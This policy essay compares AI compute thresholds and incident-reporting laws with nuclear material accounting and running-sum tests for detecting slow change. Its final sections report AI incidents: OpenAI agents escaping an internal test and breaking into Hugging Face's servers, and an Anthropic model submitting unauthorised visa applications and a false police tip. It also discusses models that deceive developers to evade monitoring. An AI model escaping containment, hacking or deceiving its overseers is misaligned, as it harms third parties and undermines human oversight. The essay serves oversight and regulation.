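Several laws now use such figures. Most of the details below come from *Beyond FLOPs*, a critical review by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

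| Rule | Threshold in operations | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The provider may contest the classification; the Commission may add models below the line | Notice to the Commission, evaluations and other duties |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 10^26 | Extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety and transparency duties |
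| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; also covers models distilled from such models | Safety and reporting duties from January 2027 |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10^23 to notify; 10^25 to prohibit | Prohibition from 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The investor notifies the Treasury or may not invest |
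| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government |

In the New York law, distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that requires transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

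These laws use compute thresholds in different ways. In California and New York, the threshold helps determine which developers the law covers, and those developers report later, for example after an incident. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Treasury's rule requires notification at one level and imposes a prohibition at a level a hundred times higher.

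The EU's wording about learning in advance affects how early a report can arrive. A company knows roughly how much compute a large run will use before starting it, because it has to reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues propose that the company report the run when it commits those resources. That could be months before the model exists, but the report would give only the size of the run and no evidence of the model's capabilities.

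The revoked US order also set a threshold for equipment, requiring reports on computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Capacity is useful to report because it doesn't depend on how a company divides its work into training runs.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast developers are learning to do more with less compute. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They then modelled capability C as

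C = k · ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used a single training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

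At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, falling below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months. By the same estimate, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 units a year for the best models overall. A trigger based only on the size of training runs would therefore miss roughly half of recent progress.

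The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates for the three Llama generations ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year, with much higher estimates for the newest generation than for the older two, for reasons the researchers could not explain. At fifty times a year, the training compute needed for a capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about seven months. The model also assumes that better algorithms help small and large runs equally, which is not true of the scale-dependent algorithms that Davidson discusses. A developer with few chips may therefore gain less than the average suggests, and small training runs may stay relatively safe for longer.

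Anthropic provided more direct evidence on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, IT之家 reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

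In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov noted that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines of models, might have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold would have covered the models that regulators most needed to know about and missed several just behind them. Missing those is less serious than missing the whole frontier, but they are much stronger than the models lawmakers had in mind when they chose 10^26 in 2023.

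McCandlish says that relying on the compute threshold alone left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. The compute threshold may not be the only reason, because the governor had vetoed an earlier bill and signed a narrower one.

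Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. This makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a single tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of gains.

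### Whether the number should rise or fall

In Europe, where the threshold is already 10^25, the worry is almost the opposite, that it will soon cover too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Act requires it to adjust the threshold as technology develops, so the dispute is about when and how.

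The two complaints are compatible because the people making them want the threshold to serve different purposes. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold for that purpose normally has to rise as companies build larger clusters, or it will cover dozens of models that are no longer near the frontier. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall, because reaching that level takes less compute each year.

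A duty to report catastrophic capability concerns a fixed level of danger, since a model's help with making a pathogen is just as dangerous when twenty other models can also provide it. But a compute threshold that fell sixfold a year would go from 10^26 operations to about 10^22 in five years and would then cover many ordinary research projects, so no choice of number fully solves the problem.

Regulators could instead adjust the measurement by multiplying a developer's compute by the efficiency of its algorithms. If efficiency had improved sixfold, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26. The IAEA's model agreement makes a similar adjustment with "effective kilograms", which count plutonium at its full weight but multiply the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% counts as 0.81 effective kilograms, and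 a kilogram enriched to 5% counts as 0.0025.

This is a better measure in principle, but only the developer has the experiments needed to measure its own efficiency, whereas anyone can apply the same formula to uranium. An industry average would understate the efficiency of the most efficient companies, which are the ones a regulator would most want to hear from.

### Compute as a first filter

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that capabilities would be a more direct basis for regulation, but argues for compute because it is available as a guide earlier. People often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, when someone may already have misused or stolen it. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect small developers, and these runs depend on very few suppliers.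 Belfield says many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls.

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, and algorithms have since done so. Erben and colleagues also describe a weakening link between compute and capability, as companies use more computation when a model answers a question, train on data generated by other models and update their models often.

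Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn go further and argue that a compute threshold will always include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. This is true, but it is mainly an objection to using compute as a test of danger. If compute is used only to filter which models get evaluated, including a harmless model leads to an unnecessary evaluation. Missing a dangerous one is worse, but regulators can reduce that risk by applying the threshold to companies rather than individual models. A developer that had trained any model above the threshold would then have to test all its strong models, including those below it. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, this rule would have covered Anthropic's other frontier models even with the threshold at 10^26.

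The two lawyers also fear that developers will stop training just below the threshold and so release worse models. That seems plausible for a small company facing expensive obligations. It is much less likely if developers only have to file a notice and run a round of tests, which cost little compared with a training run of this size.

AI-accelerated development creates a gap that a lower threshold would not close. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of deployed models, with specific exclusions. Under that definition, a company could spend 10^26 operations on agents that search for better algorithms and count none of them, because the agents' work changes no model's parameters directly. Compute for a model used only internally might also go uncounted, unless the law defined internal use as deployment. A second threshold,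 based on a company's total compute for AI research, would cover the agents' work.

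## Detecting slow change: nuclear material accounts and repeated capability tests

The next stock check should reveal the theft of a whole container of plutonium. A thief who takes 22 grams a day never leaves a noticeable gap, but after a year has 8 kg, a significant quantity. A limit on quantity is little help against such gradual theft, because no single theft comes near the limit. A developer whose models become slightly more dangerous every month has a similar difficulty in deciding when to report, even if nobody is hiding anything. Nuclear inspectors have worked on their version of the problem since the 1970s, with mixed success.

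### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The IAEA defines abrupt diversion as the removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action. A smaller removal may also count if it takes a large share of the declared stock. Protracted diversion is the removal of many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity within one material balance period, the time between two physical stocktakes.

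US regulations on nuclear material define "abrupt" differently. According to the eCFR, an abrupt loss is one that happens between two consecutive runs of the same test, so whether a loss is abrupt depends on how often the operator tests. A week-long theft is abrupt if the operator tests monthly and gradual if it tests daily. The US definition suits AI better, because a developer that tests its models twice a year will see sudden jumps in capability where one that tests monthly would see a gradual rise.

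### The balance equation

To find a loss, an operator takes stock, records everything that enters and leaves, and later takes stock again. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is what the books show minus what the operator finds:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives another 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end of the year. The books show 600 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for.

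At a site that handles only countable items, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure means something is wrong. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, so it handles liquids and powders that nobody can measure exactly. Its MUF will differ from zero even if no material is missing. The figure is negative when the operator measures more plutonium than the books show.

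A gap in a plant's nuclear material accounts is evidence of a loss only if it is larger than measurement error is likely to produce. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% in the material balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant, compared with 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant. For a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is a standard deviation of 80 kg. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. But a loss of 132 kg would set off that alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. A loss has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm only if it is another 1.645 standard deviations larger, which makes 3.29 in total, or about 263 kg. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough plutonium for about 33 bombs.

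If 8 kg went missing from this plant, the alarm would go off with a probability of about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. A thief who understands this can hide a theft within the measurement error, and the IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" among the known methods of concealment.

Closing the balance more often makes abrupt losses easier to detect. In one week the plant separates about 154 kg, so a 1% error is 1.5 kg, and a loss of about 5 kg could be detected to the same standard. (This ignores errors in measuring the material inside the plant at the start and end of the week.) But a thief who spreads 8 kg evenly over the year takes 0.15 kg a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation.

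Adding up the 52 weekly figures helps only if the weekly errors partly cancel. They do if each week's error is independent of the others, in which case the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 11 kg and the operator can detect a loss of about 36 kg. If one badly calibrated tank causes the same 1% error every week, the errors accumulate, and the smallest loss the operator can detect is still 263 kg. Statisticians call the independent errors random and the repeated error systematic, and the difference matters even more for AI tests.

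### Two shortfalls at Tokaimura

Two cases from Tokaimura, Japan, show how long it can take to explain a discrepancy that has built up slowly. The first was at a plant that made plutonium fuel, where powder stuck to the inside of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The operator had expected about 1.5 kg to stay in each box, but three of the 17 held 43 kg between them, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor. By 1994 the total was about 70 kg. Officials said they had known about the build-up since 1988, that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had checked it.

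Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, explains that this did not settle the matter because the instrument that measured the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. The IAEA therefore couldn't rule out that at least one significant quantity was missing. The agency wanted the operator to cut the glove boxes open, recover the powder and measure it in a laboratory. The operator refused until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing glove boxes, and by November 1996 it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg.

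The second case came to light in January 2003. An AFP report in Dawn said that Tokaimura's reprocessing plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the estimated amount in the fuel it had received. Officials thought that 94 kg had gone into waste water and 29 kg had decayed into another element. Some months later Japan revised its estimates to 106 kg in liquid waste and 12 kg in the metal tubes that had held the fuel. With decay included, this left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

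The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what a sender says it sent and what the recipient measures. Reactor operators estimate the plutonium in spent fuel by calculating how much the reactor should have produced. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) attributes these differences partly to poor reactor calculations and partly to poor control of material at the front end of the plant. Past data from Tokaimura showed a characteristic bias for each type of reactor. Some of the missing plutonium may therefore never have existed. Similarly, when an AI developer compares test scores with a forecast, a discrepancy may come from an error in the forecast.

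### Whether accounting meets its goals

For separated plutonium, the IAEA's traditional goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1990 that the agency could not meet this goal at large plants. He estimated that annual accounting at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant then planned for northern Japan, would reliably detect only losses above 246 kg. Lyman re-examined the problem 15 years later and found little improvement. The expected uncertainty for such plants was still 1%, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same figure. The IAEA had also stopped using an official goal based on what measurements could realistically detect. Lyman thought this might be a way to conceal how poor the measurements were.

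Defenders of the system accept the arithmetic. Ehinger and Johnson, who describe how the IAEA prepared to safeguard Rokkasho, write that inspectors always knew their measurements could not statistically detect the loss of a significant quantity at a plant of that size. They argue for adding other safeguards. The IAEA and Japan installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Inspectors also check the plutonium inside the process about every ten days, so a thief would have to evade all of these safeguards as well as the accounts.

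That is a reasonable answer, but *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017), a study mostly by IAEA analysts, acknowledges that the chance of detection by cameras and similar measures is difficult to quantify. Lyman adds that the developers of Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success to full cooperation between the plant, the state and the IAEA, which inspectors could not expect from a state that meant to divert plutonium.

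A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, supports both sides. Liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped from a broken pipe over several months in 2004 and 2005. After several safety instruments had malfunctioned, the plant's accounting staff were the first to notice, but only in the eighth month. Confirming the leak took another month. The company had earlier described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. With this method, an operator measures tanks while the plant is running, because stopping to clean out and measure everything takes about a week.

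The critics are right that accounting alone can't meet the goal at a very large plant. Anyone who designs a trigger for AI should therefore first do Miller's calculation, working out how large a change the proposed test could detect and whether a smaller one would already be dangerous.

### Adding up small deviations

A sequential test looks at a whole series of results instead of judging each one separately. The version most used for nuclear accounts is a running sum that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. After each balance the analyst calculates

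P_j = max(0, P_(j−1) + x_j/σ_j − k)

where x_j is the latest MUF, σ_j is its standard deviation and P starts at zero. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary error, which the analyst sets at half the size of the loss to be detected. The sum therefore drifts downwards while the books balance and climbs when small losses keep recurring. It can't fall below zero, so a run of good months doesn't build up credit that could hide a later theft. When P passes a limit T, the analyst raises an alarm. Analysts choose T by simulation, usually to give a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year.

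Bonner and colleagues simulated many such tests. In one scenario a plant loses 0.3 standard deviations of plutonium every month for a year. The table gives the chance that each test detects the loss.

| Test | Errors that partly cancel between months | Larger systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each monthly balance judged alone | 7% | 7% |
| Running sum of the raw balances | 18% | 11% |
| Running sum after removing predictable error | 71% | 7% |
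| Best possible test, with the pattern of loss known in advance | 82% | 11% |

In the first column, most of the error comes from measuring the plant's inventory. If the operator overestimates the stock at the end of January, January's MUF will be too low and February's too high. An analyst can predict part of each month's error from the months before and subtract it, which raises the detection rate from 18% to 71%.

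In the second column, the same measurement errors recur and push every balance in the same direction. They look like a steady loss or cancel one out, and no statistical method can make up for them. Even an analyst who knew the thief's schedule would detect the theft only 11% of the time.

### Speed and false alarms

More frequent testing isn't always better. As Bonner and colleagues recount, Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed in 1981 that if a thief spreads the loss in the way hardest to detect, a plant that closes its balance annually is more likely to detect it than one that closes it monthly. Some specialists in the 1980s believed that monthly balances would detect more. Monthly balances do find abrupt thefts sooner, but annual ones are more likely to find the slowest. Analysts responded by running two sums side by side, one with a large k and a low limit for sudden losses and one with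 a small k and a high limit for slow ones.

A pair of running sums can detect some losses much more often than a single sum. If a plant loses three standard deviations of plutonium in the last month of the year, the single running sum in the first scenario detects the loss 56% of the time, because the sum has little time to build up, while the pair detects it 80% of the time. The pair also detects the steady loss slightly more often than the single sum does, at 74%.

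An operator can also lower the limit and accept more false alarms. Lyman favours this, arguing that people accepted very sensitive airport security checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it would help little at the 8,000 kg plant. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would reduce the smallest loss the operator can reliably detect from 263 kg to about 199 kg. A loss of 8 kg would then set off the alarm 23% of the time, compared with 20% if nothing was missing. More sensitive alarms are useful only when measurements are good enough to distinguish a dangerous change from measurement error.

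### Reporting an alarm before anyone has confirmed a loss

US regulators deal with false alarms by separating the alarm from the conclusion. Their rules cover operators who hold at least five formula kilograms of the most sensitive nuclear material. A formula kilogram weights materials by their usefulness for weapons. Five of them equal 2 kg of plutonium, according to the NRC's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting*, a 1995 guide for operators.

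The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process monitoring* rule requires a test with at least a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of that size. The operator has three working days to detect it for the most attractive material and seven days for the rest. Two kilograms is tiny compared with Miller's 246 kg. Operators can aim to detect so small a loss because they divide the plant into small units and test each one separately, so little material passes through between tests. They must also investigate any difference in a unit that exceeds both 25 grams and three standard deviations, and analyse the sequence of test results for a pattern of losses or gains.

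*Alarm resolution*, 10 CFR 74.57 in the Code of Federal Regulations, governs the operator's response. If a test gives an estimated abrupt loss above five formula kilograms, the operator must telephone the NRC within 24 hours to say that it has begun to investigate an alarm, even if it hasn't shown that anything is missing. It must also stop the related processing until it has finished the planned checks, unless stopping would make the alarm harder to explain. A continuous process may run for up to 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records.

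A second duty applies to alarms of any size. Each operator agrees with the NRC on time limits for explaining its alarms. If it has not explained an alarm within the limit, it must report that within 24 hours, or on the next working day after a weekend or holiday. Under the NRC guide, staff should check for clerical errors within a day and normally finish the investigation within three days. An operator may close an alarm if it finds a calculation error that clearly caused the alarm, identifies another cause, or establishes that no material is missing.

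The guide also asks operators to write down in advance what evidence they will accept for an innocent explanation. For example, if they have no direct proof of a record-keeping error, they need two independent pieces of indirect evidence. This makes it harder for a manager under pressure to accept the first convenient explanation. The person responsible for reporting must be senior enough that colleagues will not question the decision.

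The NRC allows an operator's tests to go off fairly often, provided that investigations explain nearly all the alarms. One passage of the guide calls for fewer than one large false alarm to remain unexplained every five years, and another calls for fewer than one every ten. An alarm that remains unexplained after investigation is therefore a good sign of a real loss. For slow losses, the guide sets a more relaxed schedule, under which the operator reports a significant trend within a week of discovering it and describes the progress of its investigation every month.

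### A running sum for test scores

A developer could apply the same method to repeated tests of its models. The analysis below is original, uses invented numbers, and does not describe an established practice.

Suppose a developer tests its newest internal model every month on about 280 independent tasks that stand in for parts of a cyberattack. A score near 50% then has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from chance alone. Before the first test, the developer forecasts that the score will start at 40% and rise by 2 points a month. It has also set a capability threshold of 70%. It compares the scores with the forecast using Page's running sum, with k = 0.5 and a limit of 4. This value of k suits a persistent gap of about 3 points between score and forecast. If the forecast is right, the chance of a false alarm over a year is roughly 3%.

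| Month | Forecast | Score | Gap in standard deviations | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% | +0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 42% | 40% | −0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 44% | 47% | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 46% | 50% | +1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 48% | 50% | +0.67 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 50% | 56% | +2.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 52% | 57% | +1.67 | 4.17 |

No single score is more than two standard deviations above the forecast, so a rule that required a gap of three would never have raised an alarm. But the running sum passes its limit in month 7. A straight line through the seven scores rises by about 3 points a month and passes 70% by month 12, whereas the forecast reached 70% in month 16. The developer has learned that it probably has five months left instead of nine, while the model is still 13 points below the threshold. A duty to report at 70% would have given the government no lead time.

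The duty to report an open alarm also carries over well. In month 7 the developer would tell the government that scores were above the forecast and that it did not yet know why. It would then have a fixed time to look for innocent causes, such as test answers that had leaked into the training data or a fault in the grading. Following the NRC's approach, it would have decided beforehand what evidence it would need to accept such a cause. To blame leaked answers, for instance, it might have to show that the score fell back to the forecast on new tasks. If it found no innocent cause by the deadline, it would report again. OpenAI's preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities was an open alarm of this kind.

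A developer would need many of these sums, because many different skills can be dangerous. If each of 20 independent sums has a 3% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 46%. That is tolerable if an alarm leads only to a phone call and a few days of checks.

### What capability tests lack

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium forms and disappears only through nuclear reactions and radioactive decay, which physicists can calculate. If 10 kg is missing from one part of a plant, it must be somewhere else, and a matching surplus in the next part is good evidence of a recording error. AI capability isn't conserved in this way. A company can't calculate how skilled a model should be from the computing and data used to train it, and a gain in one model doesn't have to match a loss in another.

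A model whose scores match the forecast exactly may still be about to become dangerous, because the forecast may predict that, whereas a plant whose books balance exactly probably still has all its plutonium. In the example, a model whose score rose by exactly 2 points a month would pass 70% in month 16 without ever setting off the running sum. A trend test therefore needs a second trigger, such as a duty to report whenever the forecast puts a model over the threshold within the next six months.

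The forecast is also only an estimate, and the developer writes it. If the developer updated it after every test to fit the latest scores, the gaps would stay small and their sum would never build up, however fast the model improved. The developer could avoid this by fixing the forecast in advance, giving the government a copy, and explaining any later revisions. Even a forecast made in good faith can fail when training methods change, as they did in 2024. An alarm would still be useful then, because a government would want to know that the forecast no longer works.

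Weak elicitation is the most serious difficulty because it causes a systematic error. Suppose better prompts and tools would add 15 points to every score in the table. Averaging twelve runs of the same test would reduce the random error from 3 points to less than 1, but the average would still be 15 points too low, and the developer would be more confident in it.

The running sum might still work, because a constant error shifts the forecast and the scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. But the measured distance to the threshold would be wrong. A true score of 70% would appear as 55%, and the model in the example passed 55% in month 6, a month before the alarm. If the developer then improved its prompts, the jump in score would look like a sudden gain in ability, although the model had not changed.

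At Tokaimura the IAEA wanted a more accurate measurement method, not more readings from the same instrument. The AI equivalent would be an occasional, much more expensive test in which a separate team spends weeks getting the best performance it can from the model. The developer could then use the difference between that result and the regular monthly result to correct its monthly scores.

Inspectors do something similar when they remeasure a sample of the items a plant has declared. Bonner and colleagues explain that analysts can compare many such pairs of results to estimate each side's random and systematic errors separately. This works only for errors that the two sides don't share. If the developer and the outside team both overlooked the same way of using a model, their scores would agree, but both would be too low.

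## Reporting what has gone wrong: reactors, laboratories and AI companies

An accident can expose a capability that neither a developer nor an outside team had thought to test for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. California had a law on AI incidents, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this one. Reactor operators and laboratories must report much smaller mishaps, and some faults that have not yet caused a mishap.

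### Incident deadlines in the older regimes

| Who reports to whom | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator to NRC | Declaration of an emergency | 1 hour at most |
| Reactor operator to NRC | A shutdown that the plant's licence conditions require; an unplanned emergency shutdown | 4 hours |
| Reactor operator to NRC | Serious damage to a safety barrier; a condition that could have disabled a safety function | 8 hours |
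| Operator under IAEA safeguards to NRC | Loss above a set limit; unexpected change in containment | Immediately |
| State to affected states and IAEA | Nuclear accident whose effects may cross a border | "Forthwith" |
| Laboratory to CDC or APHIS | Theft, loss or release of a select agent | Immediately, then a form within 7 days |
| Institution to NIH | Accident with genetically modified organisms | Immediately or within 30 days, depending on the exposure |
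| State to WHO | Event that may be an international emergency | 24 hours after assessment |

The reactor deadlines come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. Operators have eight hours to report a condition that "could have prevented" the plant from shutting down safely, removing leftover heat, containing radioactive material or limiting the effects of an accident. If an engineer discovers a design error that would have disabled the emergency cooling, the operator must report it even if the plant has never needed that cooling. Operators don't have to report the failure of a single part under this rule if a working backup in the same system could have done its job.

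Operators need not report an emergency shutdown that was part of a planned test sequence, but they must report an unplanned one that happens during the same test.

Operators must still report an event if they discover it within three years of when it happened. After the first call, while an event continues, they must immediately report any worsening, the results of their assessments and information about "plant behavior that is not understood". An AI developer will rarely understand a new kind of failure on the first day, so a duty to report what it does not yet understand and then follow up would suit it better than one deadline for a full explanation.

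Those were the rules in July 2026, when the regulations also included a second set for plants licensed under a newer framework, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*. It keeps the three deadlines but doesn't require immediate reports of conditions that "could have prevented" a safety function. It does require them for any unplanned movement of a significant amount of radioactive material, perhaps because newer designs don't all rely on the same safety systems. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, so these deadlines may change again.

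Safeguards rules also require reports of some events in which no material is lost. The NRC requires operators under IAEA safeguards to telephone immediately if containment changes unexpectedly and someone could now remove material without authorisation, for example through a hole in a storeroom wall. The AI equivalent would be a flaw in the system that isolates a model during testing, or in the one that protects its weights.

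The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident also requires a state to notify other countries, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident has released or is likely to release radioactive material that could affect their safety. The state must report what happened, when and where, and then send updates on the cause, the weather and the expected course of the release. The convention sets no deadline in hours, and it leaves the state to judge whether a release could affect its neighbours' safety. Governments negotiated it after the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later.

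### Laboratories and outbreaks

US laboratories must report the theft or loss of a select agent even if they later recover it, and an accident that exposes a worker counts as a release.

The NIH Guidelines, which cover research with genetically modified organisms, require less certainty about an exposure before it must be reported when the organisms are more dangerous. At biosafety level 2, where researchers handle moderately dangerous organisms, institutions must immediately report an accident that clearly exposed someone. At levels 3 and 4, a possible exposure is enough. Institutions have 30 days to report other significant accidents and violations. An AI law could similarly require reports of unconfirmed incidents only from developers whose models already score highly on tests of dangerous skills.

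Neither set of rules helps with a disease that nobody has seen before. The International Health Regulations deal with this through a decision instrument, a flow chart that each state uses to decide whether to notify the WHO. A state must always notify a case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For a second list, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, it must answer four questions:

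1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The state should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so the WHO should hear within about three days.

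The same questions apply to any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause is unknown. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no identified cause, like the one in Wuhan in December 2019, was on neither list, but it was serious and unexpected. Officials could therefore answer yes to two of the questions without knowing which virus was responsible or whether it could spread abroad.

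This flexibility makes the duty easier to evade than a fixed list would be, because officials can avoid a report by describing an outbreak as mild or ordinary. They also have a reason to do so, since a notification may itself lead other countries to impose the trade restrictions that the fourth question covers.

### What counts as an AI incident

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states, including California, New York and Illinois, have since passed laws on incident reporting.

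| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Tests and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Covered, except deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| New York's amending bill | The same | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same; the report must state whether internal use was involved |
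| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | Disputed, because the Act exempts research |
| White House statement, October 2026 | "Incidents" involving a company's models | Immediately | Covered in practice |

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the bill amending the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both use the term "critical safety incident". The New York bill replaces the text signed in December 2025 with one close to California's. In both, catastrophic harm means harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only kind of incident that does not require harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get round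 controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

New York's legislators intended these reports partly to reveal dangerous capabilities early. They wrote in their bill's findings that reporting lets the government monitor effectively if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But the bill's definitions do little to achieve this. A company that found its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have no incident to report until someone had used the model to cause harm.

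New York's deadline is better designed than California's. It runs from when a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so a company can't delay reporting by leaving its investigation open.

The EU's reporting duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The definition of a serious incident remains vague. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms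 undefined or loosely described, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

No US federal statute requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026), Merken and Scarcella explained that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. General laws apply if the event exposes personal data or matters to investors. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

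The White House went further on 9 October. Anthropic had told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. One of its models had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The leaders of the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. The requirement applies to all AI companies, but the task force did not define an incident or name a penalty.

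The statement therefore has more political than legal force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first official meeting six days later. One of the task force's leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that gives early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users getting round a model's safeguards). The task force's 120 days end in February 2027.

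A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in the visa case, because most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the incidents, when no deadline had begun to run. Anthropic discovered them in late September and contacted the State Department about two weeks later, on 8 October. By then the first application was more than four months old.

### The Hugging Face breach

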